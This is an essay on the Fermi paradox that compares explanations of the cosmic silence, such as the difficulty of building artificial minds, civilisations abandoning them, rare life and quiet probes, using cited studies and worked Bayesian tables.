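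Ten times as many launches would leave only one galaxy in 1,000 untouched. That rate is one launch per 100,000 galaxies, or about one for every 10 quadrillion (10<sup>16</sup>) stars. For waves travelling at nearly the speed of light, one launch per billion galaxies would fill half the universe.

These limits apply to launches rather than to civilisations. If every galaxy had produced 50 million civilisations, as Garrett's figures imply for ours, at most about one civilisation in 50 trillion could have launched a wave at a tenth of the speed of light, or the waves would have filled half the universe. For the Milky Way alone, the same figures required a success rate below about one in 70 million. Including other galaxies therefore makes universal restraint or collapse even less plausible, at least for anyone who thinks our existence is evidence against a full universe. Kipping points out that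 under SSA our existence is hardly evidence of that.

In comments to Universe Today, Kipping doubts that any obstacle in our future could stop every civilisation, since somebody wiser than us would surely get past it. He also struggles to identify one in our past. Life appeared early in Earth's history, which he takes as a strong sign that it starts easily, and some biologists deny that the later steps were hard. "Frankly, I don't have a good answer for this," he says.

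Sandberg and colleagues answer the point about early life by arguing that, if intelligence usually takes billions of years to evolve, only planets where life began early will have anyone to notice when it began. Our early start is then weak evidence about how easily life starts elsewhere. Kipping's figure for a half-full universe is a success rate of one in 10<sup>17</sup> stars. That seems implausibly small as a result of how civilisations behave, but chemistry could easily produce such a rate, given an uncertainty of 200 factors of ten.

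### A 73 per cent chance of being alone

The business professor Ethan Mollick commissioned Claude, one of Anthropic's AI models, to weigh these possibilities together in *Where is everybody?* (2026). Over about two days, Claude simulated 2 million universes, each with its own values for unknowns such as the number of habitable planets and the chance that a civilisation keeps spreading. Only separate runs of the same AI reviewed the work.

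The analysis then tested which simulated universes fitted four facts: life on Earth began early but people arrived late, no other civilisation has visibly settled here, no known galaxy has had its starlight harvested, and 60 years of radio searches have found nothing.

| Explanation | Before the evidence | After the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody else in the visible universe | 26% | 39% |
| Nobody else in the Milky Way | 21% | 33% |
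| Others arose here but never spread | 10% | 16% |
| Others are spreading but have not arrived | 3% | 4% |
| Others are here but hard to spot | 3% | 4% |
| Others are here and hiding | 1% | 2% |
| Others are here and obvious | 36% | Under 1% |

The first two rows add up to the headline figure, a 73 per cent chance that we are alone in the Milky Way with nobody on the way from another galaxy. The evidence did little except remove the last row, obvious settlers. Beforehand, that row had 36 per cent of the total and being alone had 47 per cent. With the last row gone, being alone has 47 out of the remaining 64, or 73 per cent.

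Most of the result therefore comes from the starting assumptions. When Claude reran the analysis 400 times with randomly chosen assumptions, the typical chance of being alone was 56 per cent, and nine runs in ten gave a chance between 26 and 78 per cent. Assumptions taken from other well-known views give chances as low as 13 per cent or as high as 94. For someone sure that life starts easily, the most likely explanation is that others arose and never spread.

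Difficulty and abandonment belong in that third row, along with collapse, impractical starships and machines that prefer to stay at home. On the main assumptions, these explanations have a combined probability of 16 per cent. That figure depends heavily on the starting assumption of a 15 per cent chance that some barrier stops every civilisation from spreading. We cannot tell from the evidence whether such a barrier exists or expansion is merely very rare.

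The result depends more on how we treat our own existence than on any other assumption. The 73 per cent figure comes from taking the Earth as given and drawing no conclusion from the fact that we exist. Under SSA, with everyone in every civilisation as the reference class, the chance that we are alone falls to 54 per cent, and the chance that others never spread rises to 45 per cent. Under SIA, the chance that we are alone drops below 1 per cent.

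Followers of SIA can therefore hardly use the argument that life is rare. Kipping notes that they need another explanation for why we don't see a crowded universe, and suggests that waves of machines limit the number of observers.

### Machines that stay at home

In their Scientific American article *Most Aliens May Be Artificial Intelligence, Not Life as We Know It*, Martin Rees and Mario Livio argue that most alien intelligence is probably electronic. Chemistry limits the size and power of living brains, but not of computers. Machines might overtake people within a century or two, and could then last for billions of years. If other civilisations have developed in the same way, we would be very lucky to catch one in the short period when living beings were still in charge. The machines might prefer deep space, where weightlessness makes it easier to build large structures.

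Such long-lived machines seem to make the silence harder to explain. Rees and Livio answer that machines free of natural selection need not want to expand and might spend a billion years in quiet contemplation.

This shows that a machine civilisation could stay at home, but nearly all of them would have to stay at home to explain the silence. Rees and Livio also write that we won't be able to fathom the machines' motives, which makes it hard to be confident that so many would prefer contemplation. Walton also objects that selection would begin again among any machines that copied themselves.

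If Rees and Livio are right, artificial minds are common, so they are neither too hard to create nor widely abandoned. Rees and Livio also ask whether the machines might be philosophical zombies, which behave intelligently but have no inner life. In that case sentience could still be hard to create, but the machines' contemplative habits, not that difficulty, would explain why we don't see them. Rees and Livio would find a future that belonged to zombies bleak, but think we should welcome one that belonged to conscious machines.

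In other proposals, machines have a practical reason to stay at home. The futurist John Smart's transcension hypothesis holds that advanced civilisations turn inward, towards ever denser and more efficient computing. In the aestivation hypothesis, which Sandberg helped to develop, they lie dormant until the universe has cooled, because computing takes less energy at lower temperatures. Critics have questioned whether waiting would save any energy. Both hypotheses assume that the machines exist, so neither requires them to be hard to create or civilisations to give up first.

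### An AI with no interest in empire

In a May 2026 article for the Russian science newspaper *Troitsky Variant*, Sergey Popov offered a more specific reason for machines to stay put. He argues that as a civilisation becomes too complex for its members to manage, they hand more of its major decisions to AI. He thinks people want to expand across the Galaxy largely for prestige or romance, and that a rational AI would not share these motives and would see little point in expanding. *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter*, by the independent researcher Sergey Ivliev, summarises and disputes this argument.

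This partly avoids the objection that no single custom could govern thousands of alien cultures. Customs differ from planet to planet, but good reasoning might lead to the same conclusion everywhere, as arithmetic does. Ivliev replies that rational choices depend on goals. An AI that cared only about comfort on its home planet might reject interstellar probes, while an equally rational one that wanted to study life elsewhere would send them.

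Popov's explanation also works only if civilisations hand over their decisions before they launch anything. If Ellery is right that a self-replicating probe needs only modest intelligence, an ambitious species could send one while still making its own choices.

In Popov's account, civilisations give up expansion, and only after they have built advanced AI. A civilisation that failed to build AI, or banned it, would have no rational adviser to advise it against a romantic adventure, and might be more likely to set off across the Galaxy in person. Popov would need something else to stop those civilisations.

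### Cheap and quiet probes

Ivliev accepts that a sensible AI would have no use for a galactic empire, but thinks it would want backups. A civilisation in one planetary system could lose everything to a war, a nearby stellar explosion or a failure of its own AI. Small probes could carry its knowledge elsewhere, perhaps along with genetic material, and study other planets with life. They could work with little power, stay dormant for long periods and copy themselves only within set limits.

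His 10-kilogram probe would have 12.5 gigawatt-hours of kinetic energy at 1 per cent of the speed of light. About 10,000 stars lie within 100 light-years, so a civilisation could send a probe to each over 10,000 years by launching one a year. This would take an average of 1.4 megawatts, roughly what one large wind turbine produces, and each trip would take at most 10,000 years. If each successful probe then made two or three more from local material, there would be between a million and a billion probes within a few million years.

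These figures are somewhat too low. They leave out the fuel needed to stop at the destination, and 10 kilograms is very light for a machine that has to mine, repair itself and build successors. But the argument holds even if the energy needed is much higher. A 10-tonne probe at the same speed would have 12.5 terawatt-hours of kinetic energy, which the world's power stations now generate in under four hours.

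Ivliev argues that a civilisation should send backups if *pV* > *c*, where *p* is the chance of a local catastrophe, *V* is the value the civilisation places on its own survival and knowledge, and *c* is the share of its energy the programme would use. That share would be tiny, so even a civilisation that spent nearly all its resources on contemplation at home should be willing to send them.

The weak point is *c*, because energy may be the smallest part of the cost. A probe that copied itself for a million years could become a rival, the danger that worried Sagan and Newman. A cautious AI could decide that a backup was more dangerous than the catastrophe it was meant to insure against. Ivliev would answer with strict limits on copying, or with probes that can't copy themselves at all. His argument also works if only a few civilisations accept the risk, whereas caution explains the silence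 only if nearly all of them refuse it.

### Whether nobody came or nobody noticed

Ivliev concludes that no old civilisation with its own AI-run space industry arose close enough to reach us, even though his argument seems to lead to a Galaxy full of inconspicuous machines. If backups are so useful and take so few resources, even one such civilisation should have left probes in the Solar System or around nearby stars, and nobody has found any.

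He considers three other reasons why we haven't seen any probes. They may be much sparser than he expects or too small for us to detect, or every civilisation may have ethical or social reasons not to send any. He prefers his own explanation because it doesn't require independent civilisations to agree on secrecy or restraint. Hidden probes could explain why we've seen none only if all of them stayed below the limits of our searches for billions of years and none ever used resources on a large scale.

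The quieter the probes are, though, the less our failure to see them counts as evidence against them. Suppose you think there is an even chance that a small, dormant probe lies somewhere in the Solar System, and that the few searches so far had a 1 per cent chance of finding it. Their failure lowers the probability only from 50 to 49.7 per cent. If the searches had had a 90 per cent chance of finding it, their failure would lower the probability to 9 per cent.

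Ivliev's conclusion is therefore much stronger for a long-lived network of probes than for a single visitor. Over a billion years, copying errors or a change of policy would give a network many chances to become conspicuous, while a probe that arrived once and broke down would have none.

Sagan and Newman suggested two other ways machines could exist without being noticed here. Visitors might have bypassed the Solar System because intelligence was evolving in it, a version of the zoo hypothesis, in which aliens choose to leave us alone. Or some civilisations might build probes that hunt other probes. Kipping cites work by the astrophysicist Duncan Forgan against both ideas. A shared policy of avoidance would be hard to maintain across a Galaxy that a message can take 100,000 years to cross, and Forgan found that hunters generally do little to reduce the number of probes.

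If undetected machines are already here, neither difficulty nor abandonment is needed to explain why we haven't seen any. If Ivliev is right that none ever came, it is still unclear what stopped them. He suspects that the decisive obstacle comes shortly before a civilisation's space industry can run itself, a stage he guesses is 50 to 200 years away for us. That obstacle could be difficulty, abandonment or collapse. But his argument holds equally well if life is so rare that nobody nearby ever got that far, which he accepts is possible. Difficulty could also play a part in Corbet's mundane Galaxy, where technology levels off and explorers get bored, because the plateau might come before machines can look after themselves.

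Ivliev recommends searching the Moon, the asteroids and other places where a small object could survive for a very long time. Finding one ancient probe would settle more than any number of empty surveys, because it would show that at least one other civilisation had existed and had sent a machine between the stars. It would not necessarily show that the machine had ever felt anything.

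## Comparing the two explanations by their odds

Until someone finds an alien probe, the main evidence is silence, which may still be more probable under one explanation than the other. Miller and Felton (2017) came close to comparing difficulty and abandonment this way in *The Fermi paradox, Bayes’ rule, and existential risk management*.

### Failures that we would have seen

Miller and Felton asked which strategies for avoiding extinction earlier civilisations are likely to have tried. Almost all of them would have tried the promising strategies that need few resources. Since none seems to have survived to settle the Galaxy, Miller and Felton think we should expect less of those strategies than we otherwise would.

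A failed attempt to build a friendly AI, a superintelligence designed to protect its makers, might leave a trace, because a runaway machine could spread through space. We have seen no sign of this, so Miller and Felton infer that civilisations have not repeatedly tried to build a friendly AI and lost control of it. They conclude, in a passage quoted in Turchin and Yampolskiy's *“Cheating Death in Damascus” Solution to the Fermi Paradox*, that we should be slightly more willing to try. But they also offer a counterargument, quoted in Yampolskiy's *On Controllability of AI* (2020), that earlier civilisations may have held back because they found that a friendly AI was "too difficult or too dangerous" to build.

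That is almost the choice between difficulty and abandonment. But a friendly AI might be too difficult only because nobody can make a superintelligence safe, even if an unsafe one is easy to build. A civilisation that stopped for this reason would have abandoned something it was able to create.

Miller (2018), in *When two existential risks are better than one*, argues that the more likely the Great Filter is to endanger us, the less likely hostile AI is to do so, because hostile AI that spread would be visible. Miller therefore assumes that we face at most one of these dangers.

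He concludes that convincing evidence for both dangers might be better news than convincing evidence for one. In a medical example, two fatal diseases never occur together, and each affects 20 per cent of patients. A laboratory gets both results right for nine patients in ten, but for the tenth it tosses a coin for each result. Someone who tests positive for only one disease has a 93 per cent chance of being ill. Someone who tests positive for both has only a 40 per cent chance, because the laboratory must have been tossing coins. Similarly, if we had apparently strong evidence for two dangers that can't both be real, we should suspect that we are bad at judging such evidence.

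### How many civilisations would have to give up

A simple model makes the comparison more exact. Let *N* be the number of civilisations within range that reached the stage of trying to build artificial minds, *a* the chance that each one finishes, and *v* the chance that we would notice the result. The chance that a civilisation finishes and we notice is *av*. If the civilisations act independently, the chance that we notice nothing from any of them is

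(1 − *av*)<sup>*N*</sup>

If artificial minds are impossible to build, the chance of silence is 1, however many civilisations try. *Fermi's paradox, extraterrestrial life and the future of humanity* (Verendel and Häggström, 2015) treats the silence similarly, as a long series of failed trials on perhaps 10<sup>22</sup> planets that could support life.

The table shows what share of civilisations must give up or collapse for there to be an even chance of silence. The last row uses the number of civilisations that Garrett's figures imply.

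| Civilisations | If we would notice half of finished minds | If we would notice 1 in 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 87% | None |
| 100 | 98.6% | 31% |
| 1,000 | 99.86% | 93% |
| 50 million | 99.999997% | 99.99986% |

For abandonment to explain the silence, almost every civilisation would have to give up, which is the main objection to it. Sandberg and colleagues remark that even if 99 per cent of civilisations destroyed themselves, this would do little to explain the silence. In the model, if 99 per cent of 1,000 civilisations gave up, about ten would finish, and with *v* at one half, the chance of noticing none of them would be less than 1 per cent. The blogger Scott Alexander (2014), in *Don’t fear the Filter*, rejects nuclear war and global warming as explanations because a filter must work with almost no exceptions.

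The objection is much weaker if there were few civilisations or if their machines are hard to see. If we would notice only one finished mind in 100, all ten civilisations in the top row could succeed and we would still have a 90 per cent chance of seeing none.

### A completion rate that nobody knows

The table assumes a known completion rate, but nobody knows how often civilisations finish the minds they start to build. Suppose they all share one rate, and every value from zero to 100 per cent is equally likely. If we would notice every finished mind, the chance of seeing none is then 1/(*N* + 1).

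To see why, imagine picking a random number between 0 and 1 for the shared completion rate, then another for each civilisation. A civilisation finishes if its number is lower than the rate. All *N* civilisations fail only if the rate is the lowest of the *N* + 1 numbers, and each number is equally likely to be the lowest.

With 1,000 civilisations, the chance of silence is therefore 1 in 1,001. If we knew that each civilisation had a 50 per cent chance of finishing, the chance of silence would be only about 1 in 10<sup>301</sup>. The two figures differ because the first allows for a very low shared rate, which would explain all the failures together.

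Verendel and Häggström warn that assuming all values are equally likely is not neutral. This assumption gives almost no probability to extremely small values. For example, if life can begin only when a particular long molecule forms by chance, it might start on fewer than one planet in 10<sup>50</sup>, but the assumption gives that possibility a probability of 10<sup>−50</sup>. They also try a log-uniform distribution, under which a rate between 1 in 10 and 1 in 100 is as likely as one between 1 in 100 and 1 in 1,000, and so on down to 1 in 10<sup>100</sup>.

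*Do SETI Optimists Have a Fine-Tuning Problem?* (Kipping and Lewis, 2024) discusses another possibility, which the physicist Edwin Jaynes illustrated in 1968 with the example of adding an unknown compound to many beakers of water in the same laboratory. We should expect the compound to dissolve in nearly all of the beakers or in almost none. It would dissolve in about half only if the small differences between the beakers happened to determine whether it dissolved. Jaynes therefore gave the most weight to rates near zero and near 100 per cent.

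Kipping and Lewis find a similar pattern by comparing how often technological species appear with how often they die out. If species appear at an empty site 1,000 times as fast as they disappear from an occupied one, they will occupy 99.9 per cent of sites. If they disappear 1,000 times as fast as they appear, they will occupy 0.1 per cent. The universe is partly full only when the two rates are similar, and there is no obvious reason why they should be.

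The next table applies these assumptions to the completion rate, again supposing that we would notice every finished mind.

| Assumption about the completion rate | Chance of silence with 10 civilisations | With 1,000 civilisations |
|---|---|---|
| Known to be 50% | 0.1% | 1 in 10<sup>301</sup> |
| Unknown, all values equally likely | 9% | 0.1% |
| Unknown, probably near 0 or 100% (Jaynes) | 18% | 1.8% |
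| Log-uniform, down to 1 in a million | 79% | 46% |
| Log-uniform, down to 1 in 10<sup>100</sup> | 99% | 97% |

On the last assumption, the silence is almost no evidence against abandonment. But such low rates are more plausible for the origin of life than for behaviour, since it is hard to see why only one civilisation in 10<sup>50</sup> would finish something they could all finish.

Jaynes's argument might also apply to choices. If the rewards of building artificial minds far outweighed the fear of them everywhere, nearly every civilisation would finish, and if the fear far outweighed the rewards, hardly any would. Kipping and Lewis say that this holds even when conditions vary a great deal, because there is no reason to expect the tipping point to fall within the range of those conditions. But a completion rate close to zero is not enough to explain the silence, since even a rate of 1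 per cent would leave about ten finished projects among 1,000 civilisations. A law of nature allows no such exceptions and does not lapse or change with governments.

Different assumptions about the unknown rates can also change whether a discovery is good or bad news. Verendel and Häggström calculate how finding primitive life on another planet should change our expectations of becoming a civilisation visible across the universe. If the chances of life, intelligence and expansion are independent of one another, the discovery is bad news, as Hanson and Bostrom had argued. But some universes may be more favourable to complexity of every kind. If the three chances are always equal, finding life suggests that all three are fairly high, so it is good news. Verendel and Häggström think this last assumption is too extreme, but it shows that the silence alone doesn't make the discovery bad news.

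### A trap that catches everyone

The silence would be as likely under abandonment as under difficulty if the same danger stopped every civilisation before it finished an artificial mind. To do this, the danger would have to act quickly. *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations* (2017) models the risk that someone will use biotechnology to destroy civilisation. It predicts that half of all civilisations will end within a period of decades to centuries, and that only one in 10<sup>24</sup> will remain after 80 such periods. If the period were a century, reaching that point would take 8,000 years, and more than half of civilisations would survive the first 80 years, which is about the time between the first electronic computers and today's AI on Earth.

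In a discussion of the forum post *The Great Filter is early, or AI is hard*, one commenter suggests that species may usually die when they are about to develop AI. Another replies that civilisations probably discover technologies in different orders, so a destructive invention would stop them all only if every civilisation reached it just before superintelligence. One suggested candidate is AI-powered weapons, which any civilisation close to superintelligence would be able to make.

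Turchin and Yampolskiy describe a trap that depends on how civilisations reason rather than on a particular invention. They compare it with a puzzle called Death in Damascus. Death tells a man in Damascus that they will meet tomorrow. The man can stay or flee to Aleppo, but Death has already predicted his choice and will be waiting in the city he chooses. Similarly, civilisations that reason alike may all choose the plan that seems safest and die because of it. The fatal plan might be a ban on AI, if AI was the only thing that could have protected them from engineered diseases. Every civilisation would then abandon artificial minds without any agreement between them.

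The man in the puzzle could improve his chances by tossing a coin, and Turchin and Yampolskiy consider whether a civilisation could escape by choosing its technologies at random. If others have tried this, it cannot work very well, because we have seen no survivors. If 100 civilisations had tried it and it saved one in ten, there should be about ten. The same point applies to civilisations that differ by accident. A trap that depends on good reasoning might miss one that reasoned badly, and a single reckless civilisation could be enough to fill the sky with machines.

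A danger can therefore be serious without being a plausible Great Filter. *The Great Filter isn’t magic either*, a forum post prompted by a talk of Miller's, gives a hypothetical example in which a thorough study raises the estimated risk of nuclear war ending civilisation from 10 to 20 per cent. Nuclear war would then be more worrying but less likely to be the Great Filter, because a filter needs a risk of around 99.99 per cent and a thorough study is unlikely to be that far wrong. If another study instead lowered the estimate to 5 per cent by finding important facts that everyone had missed, nuclear war could become a better candidate, since other important facts might still be missing.

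Even a small chance of a perfect trap greatly raises the model's probability of silence. Suppose there is a 1 per cent chance that such a trap exists, and otherwise every completion rate is equally likely. With 1,000 civilisations, the chance of silence rises from 0.1 to 1.1 per cent. With 50 million, it rises from 1 in 50 million to 1 per cent. When there are many civilisations, the trap therefore accounts for nearly all the remaining probability of abandonment, and ordinary bans and wars account for very little.

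### Where the other evidence fits

The expected number of artificial minds we would notice is *N* × *a* × *v*. Any explanation of the silence must imply either that this number is low or that all the projects fail together. The main kinds of evidence bear on different parts of the calculation.

| Evidence | What it bears on | Effect on difficulty and abandonment |
|---|---|---|
| Searches for alien technology | *v* | Favours neither, and small or short-lived machines could escape notice |
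| Evolution and progress in AI | Whether intelligent machines can be built | Counts against difficulty |
| Theories of consciousness | Whether the machines would feel anything | Favours neither, unless the machines we could notice would have to be sentient |
| Our being human | How many conscious minds are machines | Favours neither, since both keep the number low |
| Technologies that people have given up | *a* | Counts against abandonment by choice |
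| Collapse and hostile AI | *a* and *v* | Counts against collapse if there were many civilisations, and hostile AI might be visible |
| Rare life and quiet machines | *N* and *v* | Makes both explanations unnecessary |

The evidence about *N* also affects how we should interpret the evidence about *a*. A completion rate of one in ten would be far too high to explain the silence of 1,000 civilisations. If there were only five, though, there would be at least a 59 per cent chance that none had finished.

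### How evidence from Earth changes the odds

*The Great Filter isn't magic either* points out that the silence rules out only theories that predict visible aliens. Theories that predict silence equally well keep the same relative odds, so other evidence has to decide between them. Twenty independent observations, each only twice as likely under one theory as under another, would be enough to overcome initial odds of a million to one against the first theory.

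Difficulty and abandonment can overlap, so their starting odds need some care. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne face the same problem in *AI Survival Stories*, which considers how humanity might survive AI. They distinguish a technical plateau, where the science is too hard for anyone to build extremely powerful AI, from a cultural plateau, where humanity bans it. Both descriptions would fit if people banned something that was impossible anyway. To avoid counting this case twice, they first estimate the chance that the science is too hard, then the chance of a ban if it is not. If each chance were 10 per cent, the total chance of a plateau would be 19 per cent.

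Cappelen and colleagues see problems with both plateaus. AI might help improve itself, and even without superintelligence, millions of human-level systems together could be very powerful. Some researchers expect progress to stall because developers will run out of human-written data or because larger language models will not learn to plan. Cappelen and colleagues reply that such obstacles may matter for decades but not for millennia. A ban would have to last for thousands of years, although each country would gain by breaking it. A ban on AI above a certain level would also be hard to define, while a clearer one might have to cover all machine learning or even programming languages.

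For a worked example, start with three equally likely possibilities:

- There are no other civilisations within range.
- There are other civilisations, but artificial minds are impossible to build.
- There are other civilisations that could build artificial minds, but some unknown share of them give up or collapse.

Suppose also that we would notice any finished mind, and that AI as good as today's would be 100 times less likely by now if artificial minds were impossible. The table shows the results after accounting for both the silence and AI's progress.

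| Explanation | 10 other civilisations | 1,000 other civilisations | 1,000, with a 1% chance of a perfect trap |
|---|---|---|---|
| No other civilisations | 91% | 98.9% | 97.9% |
| Difficulty | 0.9% | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| Abandonment | 8% | 0.1% | 1.1% |

With ten civilisations, abandonment is about nine times as likely as difficulty. With 1,000, abandonment is only a tenth as likely as difficulty, but allowing for the chance of a perfect trap makes the two almost equally likely. The comparison depends on whether it would be a greater coincidence for every civilisation to have given up or for people to have made this much progress towards something that can't be finished.

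The factor of 100 is the most doubtful number here. Someone who thinks there could easily be an insurmountable obstacle just beyond today's AI might expect about the same progress whether or not artificial minds are hard to create. If they reduced the factor to two, the probability that difficulty is the explanation would rise to 33 per cent in the middle column. However, the obstacle would have to be permanent, and each advance in AI leaves fewer places where it could be.

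The figures for "no other civilisations" are high partly because that possibility started with a one-in-three chance. SIA would favour the alternatives with many civilisations much more. The table also leaves out the possibility that machines exist but go unnoticed, which would make the silence less surprising however many civilisations had finished.

If humanity built machines that could maintain themselves and spread, that would refute the claim that nobody can, and it would also count against the explanation that civilisations give up first. Suppose that all civilisations have the same chance of success, that every value of that chance seemed equally likely at first, and that 1,000 civilisations have already failed. The next would have a 1 in 1,002 chance of succeeding. Our success would therefore be very surprising if many others had tried before us, but not if we were the first.

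### If only sentience is hard

The calculation changes if intelligence is easy to create and only sentience is hard. If 1,000 civilisations each had a 50 per cent chance of building unfeeling machines that spread, and we had a 50 per cent chance of noticing each civilisation that did, the chance of seeing none would be 0.75<sup>1,000</sup>, or about 1 in 10<sup>125</sup>. That chance is the same whether sentient machines are impossible to build or every civilisation refuses to build them, because neither would stop civilisations from building unfeeling ones.

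The silence therefore favours neither explanation. Someone who initially thought hard-to-create sentience was three times as likely as a universal ban on sentient machines should still think so after observing the silence. If civilisations also gave up non-sentient machines, giving those up would be the reason for the silence, even if sentience was hard to create.

Hard sentience regains an advantage if a machine must be sentient to do anything we could notice. Suppose there is a 1 per cent chance of this, and that civilisations finish whatever capable machines are possible at some unknown shared rate, with every rate equally likely. Suppose also that we would still notice half of the results. The chance of silence is then about 1 in 500 if sentience is possible and about 1 in 80 if it is impossible, so the silence favours hard sentience by six to one. Almost all of that advantage comes from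 the 1 per cent chance, so it would shrink if engineers on Earth built a self-sufficient machine and had good reason to think that it felt nothing.
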